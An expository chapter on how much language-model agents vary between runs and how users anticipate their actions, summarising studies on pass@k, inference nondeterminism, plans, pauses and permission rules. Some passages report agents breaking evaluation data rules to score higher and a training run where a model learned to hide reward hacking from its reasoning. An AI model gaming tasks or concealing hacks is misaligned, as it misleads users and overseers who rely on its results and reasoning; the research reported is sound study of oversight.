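A suitable experiment with the table-clearing robot would compare legible with straight reaches and include some bottles that the robot can't grip. The researchers would count how often people step in for the bottles it would drop and how often they step in needlessly. Legible reaches might help people move out of the way sooner without changing either count, unless the robot also moved differently when its grip was uncertain.

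## How much language-model agents vary between runs, and why

Suppose a traveller asks a language-model agent to cancel a flight and claim a refund. The agent looks up the booking, checks the airline's rules, cancels the flight and gets the money back. The next day, a colleague gives the agent the same instruction for an identical booking. This time it cancels the flight before checking the rules, and the colleague loses the refund.

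People can learn how a robot arm moves by watching it, because it usually reaches for the same bottle in much the same way each time. Watching an agent is less useful when its actions or results differ between runs of the same task, which is called run-to-run variability. Several groups measured this variability in 2026, and one tried to separate its causes.

### Outcomes, paths and side effects

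The two cancellations had different outcomes. Two runs can also reach the same outcome by different paths, or have different side effects, as when the agent also cancels the traveller's hotel. Different paths matter to someone who has to approve each step, but a traveller who only wants the refund can ignore them, just as the robot's partner could ignore which of two grips the robot used on a bottle.

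*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares the paths of different runs in two ways. One measure compares how often each kind of action occurs, and the other compares the order. Suppose one run looks up the booking, checks the rules and cancels, while another checks the rules, looks up the booking and cancels. The actions are the same, so the first measure gives a perfect score of 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires replacing two of its three actions, so the second measure gives 1/3.

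Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each attempted two sets of tasks five times. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. The other has 26 simulated customer-service requests from a test called τ-bench. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time, but the order of those actions varied more. The amount of computation also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, so a user may be unable to predict the bill even when the answer is always right.

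Some runs also break rules that others follow. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested agents on improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. It combined three agent programs with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation. Those 10 runs included the seven highest scores, so a user who chose by score alone would have picked a run that broke the rules.

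### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated outcomes. pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs of a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. Both are averages over tasks. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

For a single run, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate. With more runs, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the agent always or never succeeds at each task. The table compares two hypothetical agents.

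| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always passes 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A user can learn to anticipate only the second agent's failures. The first agent might fail at any task, including one it did perfectly yesterday. With the second, the user can learn which tasks to do without it, as players did with Marvin when its errors followed a simple rule. But unless the second agent's failures follow a recognisable pattern, the user will have to discover them one task at a time.

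In practice, nobody knows p, and researchers have to estimate it from a few runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

If four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40 percent. Cubing the observed success rate of 80 percent would give 51 percent, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

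*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Using GPT-5, the agent completed about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 percent in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly four tasks in ten.

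### How many tasks change outcome

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks such as pricing a financial option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 in all five runs.

The agent passed 84 of the 435 individual runs (19.3 percent). The 12 stable tasks account for 60 of those passes, and it passed the other 12 tasks only two times in five on average. A user who saw one randomly chosen success would therefore have had a 71 percent chance (60/84) of seeing a task that the agent passed every time.

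*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) found even more instability in a coding agent using the model GLM-5.1. The study paired each of 16 programming scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude, and ran the agent five times on each of the 32 pairs. The agent passed the automatic checks in all five runs for 15 pairs, in none for one pair, and in only some runs for the other 16. The table shows what these counts imply for different numbers of runs.

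| Runs | At least one passes (pass@k) | All pass (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 46.9% |

Podivilov and colleagues chose a mid-range model that was "shaky enough" to reveal variation, so these figures may be higher than a stronger model's would be, but strong models vary too. Sediqin and colleagues also analysed five runs per task from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run, but failed 21 of them at least once in later runs. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 on its first run and later failed 13 of them at least once. For each of the five models they examined, between 27 and 42 percent of tasks changed outcome between runs.

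Outcomes varied less in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026), which tests whether language models can write correct input for particle-physics software. Ten models running on a local computer did each of 28 tasks five times. In 231 of the 280 combinations of model and task (82.5 percent), the result was the same every time. The models gave a single response to each task and used no tools, so they had fewer chances to make mistakes than an agent that works through many steps.

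Estimates of how much an agent varies can differ from one set of runs to another. On Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues sorted scores into pass, partial and fail, and counted a task as unstable if its runs fell into more than one group. Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 22 of 87 tasks (25 percent) in one set of runs and on 23 of 50 (46 percent) in another. The 50 tasks came from the same 87, and at the first set's rate, a random sample of 50 would contain about 13 unstable tasks.

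Sediqin and colleagues take the discrepancy as a reminder that five runs are only a sample. An agent that fails one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59 percent of the time. But both sets had nearly the same number of unstable tasks, with nearly the same average changes in score, which suggests that the 50 tasks may have included almost all the unstable ones. If so, the other four models' rates on those tasks, 18 to 28 percent, may also be higher than they would be on the full set.

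### Whether newer models vary less

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy improved much more than overall reliability across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their reliability measure combines consistency, robustness to disturbances and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Consistency was one of the parts that improved little. Sediqin and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Claude Opus shows no clear trend. Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, but on Agents' Last Exam it was unstable on 38 percent of the 50 tasks, compared with 22 percent for Opus 5.

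Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. Their measure of consistent outcomes offers another possible reason. For each task, it is

(2p − 1)²

which is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. A weak model can therefore score well by failing dependably. Its users would at least know what to expect, but they would have little reason to use it.

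### How a steady average hides unsteady tasks

In the AgentLens experiment, half the cases changed outcome, but the overall quality score varied little. It averaged 67.28 out of 100 across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94.

Most changes cancel out, because when one case goes from pass to fail, another usually goes from fail to pass. If the 16 unstable cases vary independently, the total number of passes typically changes by only about two from run to run. The automatic checks make up one sixth of the quality score, and a language model's ratings of the agent's work make up the rest. A change of two cases out of 32, or about 6 percentage points, therefore moves the overall score by about 1 point.

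A larger benchmark can hide more instability. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Depending on which run they looked at, an agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. That sounds small, but 225 tasks with a 50 percent chance of success would be enough to produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

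√(225 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.015

Nearly half the benchmark could be a coin toss while the headline figure stayed within a few points of its average.

Gains and losses also cancel out in Sediqin and colleagues' data. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sonnet 4.6's repeat scores were on average 0.31 lower on unstable tasks it had originally passed and 0.47 higher on those it had originally failed. Over all tasks, the average change was at most 0.03 for any of the five models. That average may be enough for someone choosing a model for a whole company, but an employee who gives the model the same task every week needs to know how reliably it does that task.

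Even an agent's average score takes many runs to measure precisely enough to compare it with a similar agent. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the score was the probability that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. The highest and lowest averages among the six pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing, 0.0107. If a user compared two agents on the same model by running each three times, the worse agent would come out ahead between 28 and 44 percent of the time.

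### Random choice of words

A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually draws one at random:

P(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

This has the same form as noisy rationality, with a score to maximise instead of a cost to minimise and 1/T in place of β, where T is called the temperature. If only two tokens are likely and one scores 1 higher than the other, the software picks it 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

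Runs still differ at temperature zero, even though this should make them identical. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting. Rabanser and colleagues note that the reasoning models they tested don't let users set the temperature.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

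A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with demand, affects how it carries out the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that this is the main reason the order of the additions varies, in a 2025 analysis quoted by Willison (2025). Many people had assumed the order varied because a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel, and these don't always finish in the same sequence. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one comes first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

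The agent's next step can depend on how many other people are using the same server. The user can't see that number, so it is a hidden input, like the weather forecast in the thermostat example.

Thinking Machines Lab also released code that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts before this kind of code was used, and that all 1,000 texts matched afterward. Morph, which sells code-editing models, says this takes about 34 percent more computing.

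That may be an acceptable trade-off for someone who has to reproduce an agent's work exactly, perhaps to find out why it failed. But the agent's input must also be identical for its output to be identical. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected many models' success. For an agent that reads a screen, even a clock in the corner changes the input from one run to the next.

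### Small departures over many steps

A single unusual choice can change everything after it, and a long task gives the agent many chances to make one. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of departing from its usual path at each of 30 steps. The chance that it departs at least once is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

If an agent departs from its usual path at an average of one step in 50, about 45 percent of 30-step runs and 87 percent of 100-step runs will include a departure. To keep 95 percent of 30-step runs on the usual path, the agent could depart from it at no more than about one step in 600.

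The calculation assumes that departures are independent and doesn't account for whether they do any harm. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again, but one that cancels a flight too early can't always undo it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) attributes the variation it found in office software to this kind of path dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the same staff grievance three times, with very different results. On an expense claim, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model couldn't reproduce it. A Doubao model was the easiest to predict but the least useful, scoring 0.10 all three times.

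Longer or harder tasks don't always have less consistent outcomes. On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. An agent's outcomes vary most when it succeeds half the time, so a harder task may make it less consistent by lowering its success rate from near 100% to 50%, or more consistent by lowering it from 50% to zero.

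### Separating the causes

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause contributes to the variation. They ran each task three times in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and changed one thing at a time.

Setting the temperature to zero and using code whose results didn't depend on batch size removed the randomness from three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. Also making the models follow the same written plan each time brought Qwen back to 21.9 percent, made little further difference to OpenCUA, and undid most of the gain for UI-TARS-1.5.

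OpenCUA's average success rate was still 25.9 percent, well above its pass^3 of 18.0. If both the agent and the computer it operates had behaved identically every time, the two figures would have been equal, because each task would have either always succeeded or always failed. Since the model no longer varied, the remaining differences presumably came from variation in the computer, such as how quickly a window opened.

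The researchers then tested three stronger models without removing their randomness. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after hearing only "failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
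| Retries after hearing what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Cosmetic changes unrelated to the task lowered Claude's reliability by more than 5 points. GPT-5's reliability fell less, and Kimi's hardly changed, perhaps because Kimi was already inconsistent without these changes.

Clearer instructions helped all three models, though Kimi only slightly. An instruction such as "tidy up this spreadsheet" has several reasonable interpretations, so an agent may sort the rows on one run and delete the empty ones on the next, when the user wanted only one of those results. The researchers resolved such ambiguities by checking the code that would grade the task. Users don't have grading code, but they often know more about what they want than they put in the instruction.

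An agent could also ask the user. In the experiment, a program playing the user told the agent what was wrong after a failed attempt and allowed up to five retries. For Claude and Kimi, this worked better than the other remedies. Part of the benefit came from having more attempts, but agents told what was wrong did better than agents told only that they had failed. A busy person would probably help less than the simulated user, which knew the grading criteria and noticed every failure.

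For the last row of the table, the researchers started with the clearer instructions, extracted a plan from earlier runs, and refined it after further runs. This raised GPT-5 from 57.6 to 65.1 percent and Kimi from 38.2 to 42.4 percent, but Claude ended slightly below where it started. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were incomplete because it tended to solve tasks with code, which had effects that the program reviewing its runs couldn't detect. The method also relied on knowing for certain which earlier runs had succeeded.

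A higher pass^3 doesn't always mean that an agent varies less, because pass^3 also rises when the agent gets better at the tasks. The gap between average success and pass^3 helps distinguish the two. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's average from 57.6 to 68.1 percent but narrowed its gap only from 12.2 to 10.5 points, while Kimi's gap widened from 15.1 to 17.3. Most of the gain in pass^3 for these two models therefore came from succeeding more often. Retries with an explanation narrowed the gap for all three models, including Kimi's, which fell to 9.3 points.

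These experiments don't divide the variation into separate shares for each cause, because the researchers removed randomness only from the smaller models and clarified instructions only for the stronger ones. The causes also interact. A vague instruction leaves more plans open, and a slightly different screen can switch the agent from one plan to another.

### When variation is useful

A user who can check the results may prefer the less consistent agent. Of the two hypothetical agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, the one that might fail at any task will almost certainly succeed within five attempts, and needs about 1.25 on average. The other will fail at the same fifth of the tasks however often the user retries.

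Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used their recorded runs of the flight-delay task to calculate how much a user would gain by making several attempts, discarding any that broke the data rules, and keeping the one that did best on the evaluation data. The table shows how the chosen program scored on flights the agents had never seen. The starting program scored 0.7148.

| Attempts | Poor result (5th percentile) | Median | Good result (95th percentile) |
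|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Repeated attempts mainly protected the user from a bad result. They also made the result easier to anticipate, since the gap between a poor result and a good one shrank from 0.037 to 0.020. A system that uses a highly variable agent can therefore vary much less than the agent does, if it makes several attempts and passes on only the best.

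Choosing the best of several runs depends on a good check. About 3 percent of the runs broke the data rules, so ten attempts would include at least one such run about 28 percent of the time. Choosing by score alone would then often select it. The score can also overstate the improvement. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the agents' programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained.

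Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that randomness also helps an agent adapt when the screen isn't quite as expected. Their Qwen model got worse without randomness, but the other two models improved, so the benefit seems to depend on the model. Rabanser and colleagues write that in open-ended creative work, people may not want the agent to take the same path every time.

Retrying is safest when a failed attempt has no lasting effects. An agent that edits a program can make ten attempts, each on its own copy of the files, and the user can delete nine of the copies. But an agent that cancels flights changes the real booking, so its first attempt may lose the traveller the refund.

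## How users can anticipate what a language-model agent will do

A traveller who asks an agent to cancel a flight and claim a refund may want to know in advance whether it will get the money back, which steps it will take, whether it will ask before doing anything final, and what else it might change, such as the hotel booking. A user can predict some of these well and others badly.

An agent can be predictable without doing exactly the same thing each time, since different steps can lead to the same refund. An agent that always responds identically to identical requests can still surprise a user who asks it to cancel "my flight" one week and "my trip" the next, if the second request also cancels the hotel room. People seldom word a request the same way twice, so this kind of repeatability may rarely help them.

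### How much randomness limits a forecast

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the best anyone can do is to predict the likelier outcome, which will be right with probability max(p, 1 − p). In the runs that Sediqin and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 of 87 tasks every time, 12 about two times in five, and 63 never. Someone who always predicted failure would have been right 81 percent of the time. Someone who knew the usual outcome of every task would have been right about 94 percent of the time:

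(75 × 1 + 12 × 0.6) / 87 ≈ 0.94

Randomness therefore reduced a forecaster's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while not knowing which tasks the agent could do reduced it by up to 14. Randomness would matter more for an agent whose results varied between runs on more tasks, but here most of the possible improvement would come from users learning which tasks the agent could do.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

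Users mostly anticipate what an agent will do by generalizing from the few results they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after forecasts. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so they trained a program to find pairs that did.

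A more capable model can serve people worse if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. People soon learn to use A only for arithmetic. After seeing B solve hard calculus problems, they give it the easier ones too, which it gets wrong. If a right answer gains s and a wrong one costs c, then for one question of each kind A earns its user s and B earns 2s − c. B is the better choice only if c is smaller than s. With the payoffs from the Marvin game, A would earn 4 cents and B would lose 8.

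Vafa and colleagues found that larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose for them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident. The models included GPT-4, which is now very old, and newer models may fall short of people's expectations less often.

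More recent work suggests three conditions under which people generalize well. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026), 1,250 people each saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 unexplained algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did well when the algorithm used a concept they knew, the concept formed a single idea, and the algorithm applied it as they would. When any of these conditions failed, they did little better than chance.

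The complexity of the program mattered much less. People could predict some rankings made by a language model but failed to predict some made by counting words. By the same logic, an agent that files invoices by client should be easier to anticipate than one that weighs client, amount and lateness together. But the result may not extend to agents, because a ranking algorithm doesn't choose between tools or recover from errors partway through a task.

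### Explanations of earlier answers

A model's explanation could give users a rule for predicting its other answers, but the rule may be wrong. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A user would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the user, even though both answers are correct.

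Researchers test explanations by having people predict a model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with 28 volunteers and yes-or-no answers from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent with the explanations, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

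People did worst when the new question changed a premise, for example by replacing the king of France with a president. They correctly predicted 36 percent of those answers without an explanation and 40 percent with one, both worse than chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

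Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations improved the models' accuracy by about 15 and 30 percentage points, far more than they improved people's. On the questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, so a model is a poor substitute for a human user in these tests.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers users limited guidance. In it, five language models, the strongest of them Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the behavior of two Qwen models. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help the predictors. Once trained to explain themselves, the Qwen models gave explanations that helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The paper mentions that Mayne and others had found explanations helpful, perhaps because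 they used different tasks.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let users predict an agent's exact next action. For example, a traveller who knows that an agent reliably checks the airline's rules before cancelling anything can anticipate that important step without predicting everything else the agent will do.

### A plan shown before the agent acts

A plan shows users the steps an agent intends to take, so they don't have to infer them. Checking whether the steps will work is harder. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, and the agent then carried it out. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene later.

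| Task | Plan quality, rated by experts (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| 4 | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 6 | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust barely varied, while the success rate ranged from almost zero to almost 100 percent. On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86 percent of the time and the perfect ones 87 percent. In task 1, the plan put two transactions into one step, a problem nearly everyone missed, and the agent carried out only one of them.

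These people earned a bonus of only 5 pence for a correct result, so a traveller with a real refund to lose might read more carefully. But the plans were also hard to fault because they looked plausible.

### Editing the plan together

People who can edit a plan can correct its mistakes and bring it closer to what they expected, but they can also make it worse. In the same experiment, another 121 people could add, delete and split steps. Their edits improved the plan for task 1 slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4, but made all three perfect plans worse. In task 4, the share of correct results fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who could edit the plan but not intervene afterwards.

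Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and it didn't make users better at telling which plans to trust. Users deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, which suggests that many edits removed something the agent needed. Joint planning is probably most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which of two accounts to pay from. A user who only tidies up a plan may make it worse.

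### Progress reports and pauses

Progress reports let users update their forecast of an agent's actions while it works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026) presents an agent called Pista that shows its intended actions and then pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step and displays the formula and the cells involved. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all the changes at once and then summarised them.

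Afterwards, people made an average of 4.38 relevant points when explaining what Pista had done, compared with 2.94 for the other version (p = .015). Their corrections were shorter with Pista, at 13 words instead of 28, because they could refer to a single step. But people completed about the same share of the task, 53 percent with Pista and 50 percent without it.

The Pista experiment tested how well people understood what the agent had already done, and it tested the pauses, explanations and editing tools together. The best hint about anticipation comes from the interviews, in which some participants said that Pista's steps matched how they would have done the task, so they could easily spot a step that didn't fit. This agrees with Popowski and colleagues' finding that people best predicted algorithms that applied a concept the way they would themselves.

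People found it much harder to anticipate the effects of their own corrections. In a trial of an earlier version of Pista, five of eight people hesitated to change a step because they couldn't tell what would happen to the later ones. Pista therefore keeps the original sequence and builds a second one from the corrected step, so the user can compare the two. Fifteen of the 16 participants used this feature. It lets people try a change instead of predicting its effects, but it only suits actions that can be undone, such as spreadsheet edits, and not ones like cancelling a flight.

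Pauses take time and attention, and people in the early trial complained when the steps were too small. Pauses can also reassure people too much. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check its work thoroughly.

### Clarifying questions

Agents sometimes surprise users because the request was ambiguous. If "tidy up this spreadsheet" has four equally likely meanings, the agent faces 2 bits of uncertainty, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can remove at most 1 bit on average. A good question also shows the user what the agent is considering. For example, a traveller whose agent asks "Should I cancel the hotel too?" learns that the agent might have cancelled it.

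Clarification made agents more reliable in the computer-use experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, but it didn't come from real users. Pista offers some evidence from real users. Before starting, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. Nine of the 16 participants used the list, and five said it drew their attention to discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. However, asking for clarification interrupts the user, and the agent may ask about something the user has no opinion on.

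### Permission rules

A permission rule limits what the agent may change, or requires it to get approval before certain actions. It works like the policies in earlier automation, and it can hold even when the agent's steps vary widely. If the agent's software has no access to hotel bookings, the traveller doesn't need to predict whether it will cancel one. A written instruction not to change the hotel booking is weaker, because the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

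Users need to know the rules an agent follows. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, often misunderstood when and why they had to take over. Some thought they had to assign one step at a time, so they described only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Participants learned how the agents worked mainly from what happened when they used them. Knowing a rule such as "it always asks before spending money" would have let them predict one of the agent's behaviors.

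How often an agent should ask for approval depends on how reliably people catch its mistakes. Suppose an approval takes 10 seconds and undoing a wrong action takes half an hour. If people catch every mistake, asking saves time whenever more than 1 action in 180 would be wrong. If they catch only one mistake in seven, roughly how often participants in the plan experiment distrusted a flawed plan, asking saves time only when more than about 1 action in 26 would be wrong.

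He and colleagues tested a similar approach by letting some participants approve or change each action. In task 6, this raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 percent, but it took participants more effort and left most mistakes uncorrected.

### Fixed workflows and plans that worked before

In a fixed workflow, an ordinary program determines the order of the steps and the model only fills in the details. For example, the program might always look up the booking, check the rules, ask the traveller and then cancel. The user can learn this sequence once. But the program can't adapt, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that fully scripted agents can fail badly when the environment changes.

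A looser version gives the model the same written plan on every run. In the experiments, plans the model wrote before its first attempt, based only on the instruction and what was on the screen, brought no consistent benefit. Plans drawn from earlier attempts helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude.

Reusing a plan might help the user predict the agent even when it doesn't help the agent succeed. People learned to predict the robot HERB by watching it reach for bottles repeatedly, and a reused plan would give an agent's user similar repetition. The computer-use experiments measured only whether the agents succeeded, so they don't show whether anyone could predict the agents' next steps. A plan that worked last month may fail today if the airline has redesigned its website.

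### When the plan and the actions differ

Task 6 in the plan experiment shows that a correct plan can still be a poor guide to what the agent will do. One step was to select an itinerary from those the search had suggested, which left the most important choice open. Experts gave the plan full marks, and 81 percent of people trusted it. But while following the plan, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

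An agent can also do things it never announced. Suppose an agent announces a five-step plan, carries out four of the steps and takes two other actions. It has completed 80 percent of the plan, but only 67 percent of its actions were in the plan. The second figure matters more to a user worried about side effects.

Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task.

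Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed a growing share of hacks, while the drop in suspicious words suggested that the model was improving.

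In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout, so the penalty is a likely reason the model stopped mentioning it in the penalised run. The penalised run was small, did not contribute to any released model, and concerned private reasoning rather than plans written for users. But a similar reward could also make plans less informative. If developers reward a model for plans that users approve, training may favour plans that leave out whatever users tend to reject. A log of the agent's actions is therefore a better check than its own account, and a permission rule should apply to the actions themselves.

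### What carries over from robots

The clearest parallel with robotics is that people trust explicit signals more than they should. Over a third of the pedestrians in the light-band experiment walked in front of a car that didn't stop, and most people in the plan experiment trusted plans that were bound to fail. In both fields, people's confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. Viewers of an ambiguous dot were often sure of its goal, and explanations made people more confident about GPT-4 without making them much more accurate.

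The assumption that an agent will act efficiently transfers less well to language-model agents. People can roughly judge the shortest path to a bottle, but an agent's easiest method may be one they would never consider. Claude, for example, often solved desktop tasks by writing code where a person would have clicked through menus. A user who expects clicks may find this inexplicable even when it is the quickest way to finish.

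A person can watch a robot's hand and react before it arrives, but a cancellation by a language-model agent may be final by the time it appears on the screen. For actions like that, the agent has to signal what it will do before the first irreversible step, for example by presenting a plan or asking for approval.

None of these user studies tests the robotics idea of choosing early actions that make later ones obvious. An agent tidying a spreadsheet could start with one row in a copy of the file, which would show whether it meant to sort rows or delete them. Researchers could test whether this helps by pausing the agent there and asking people what it will change next. Paying people more for closer predictions could make them take the task seriously. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Kelly and others that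 paid participants this way for predicting how accurately an AI would answer 12 trivia questions.
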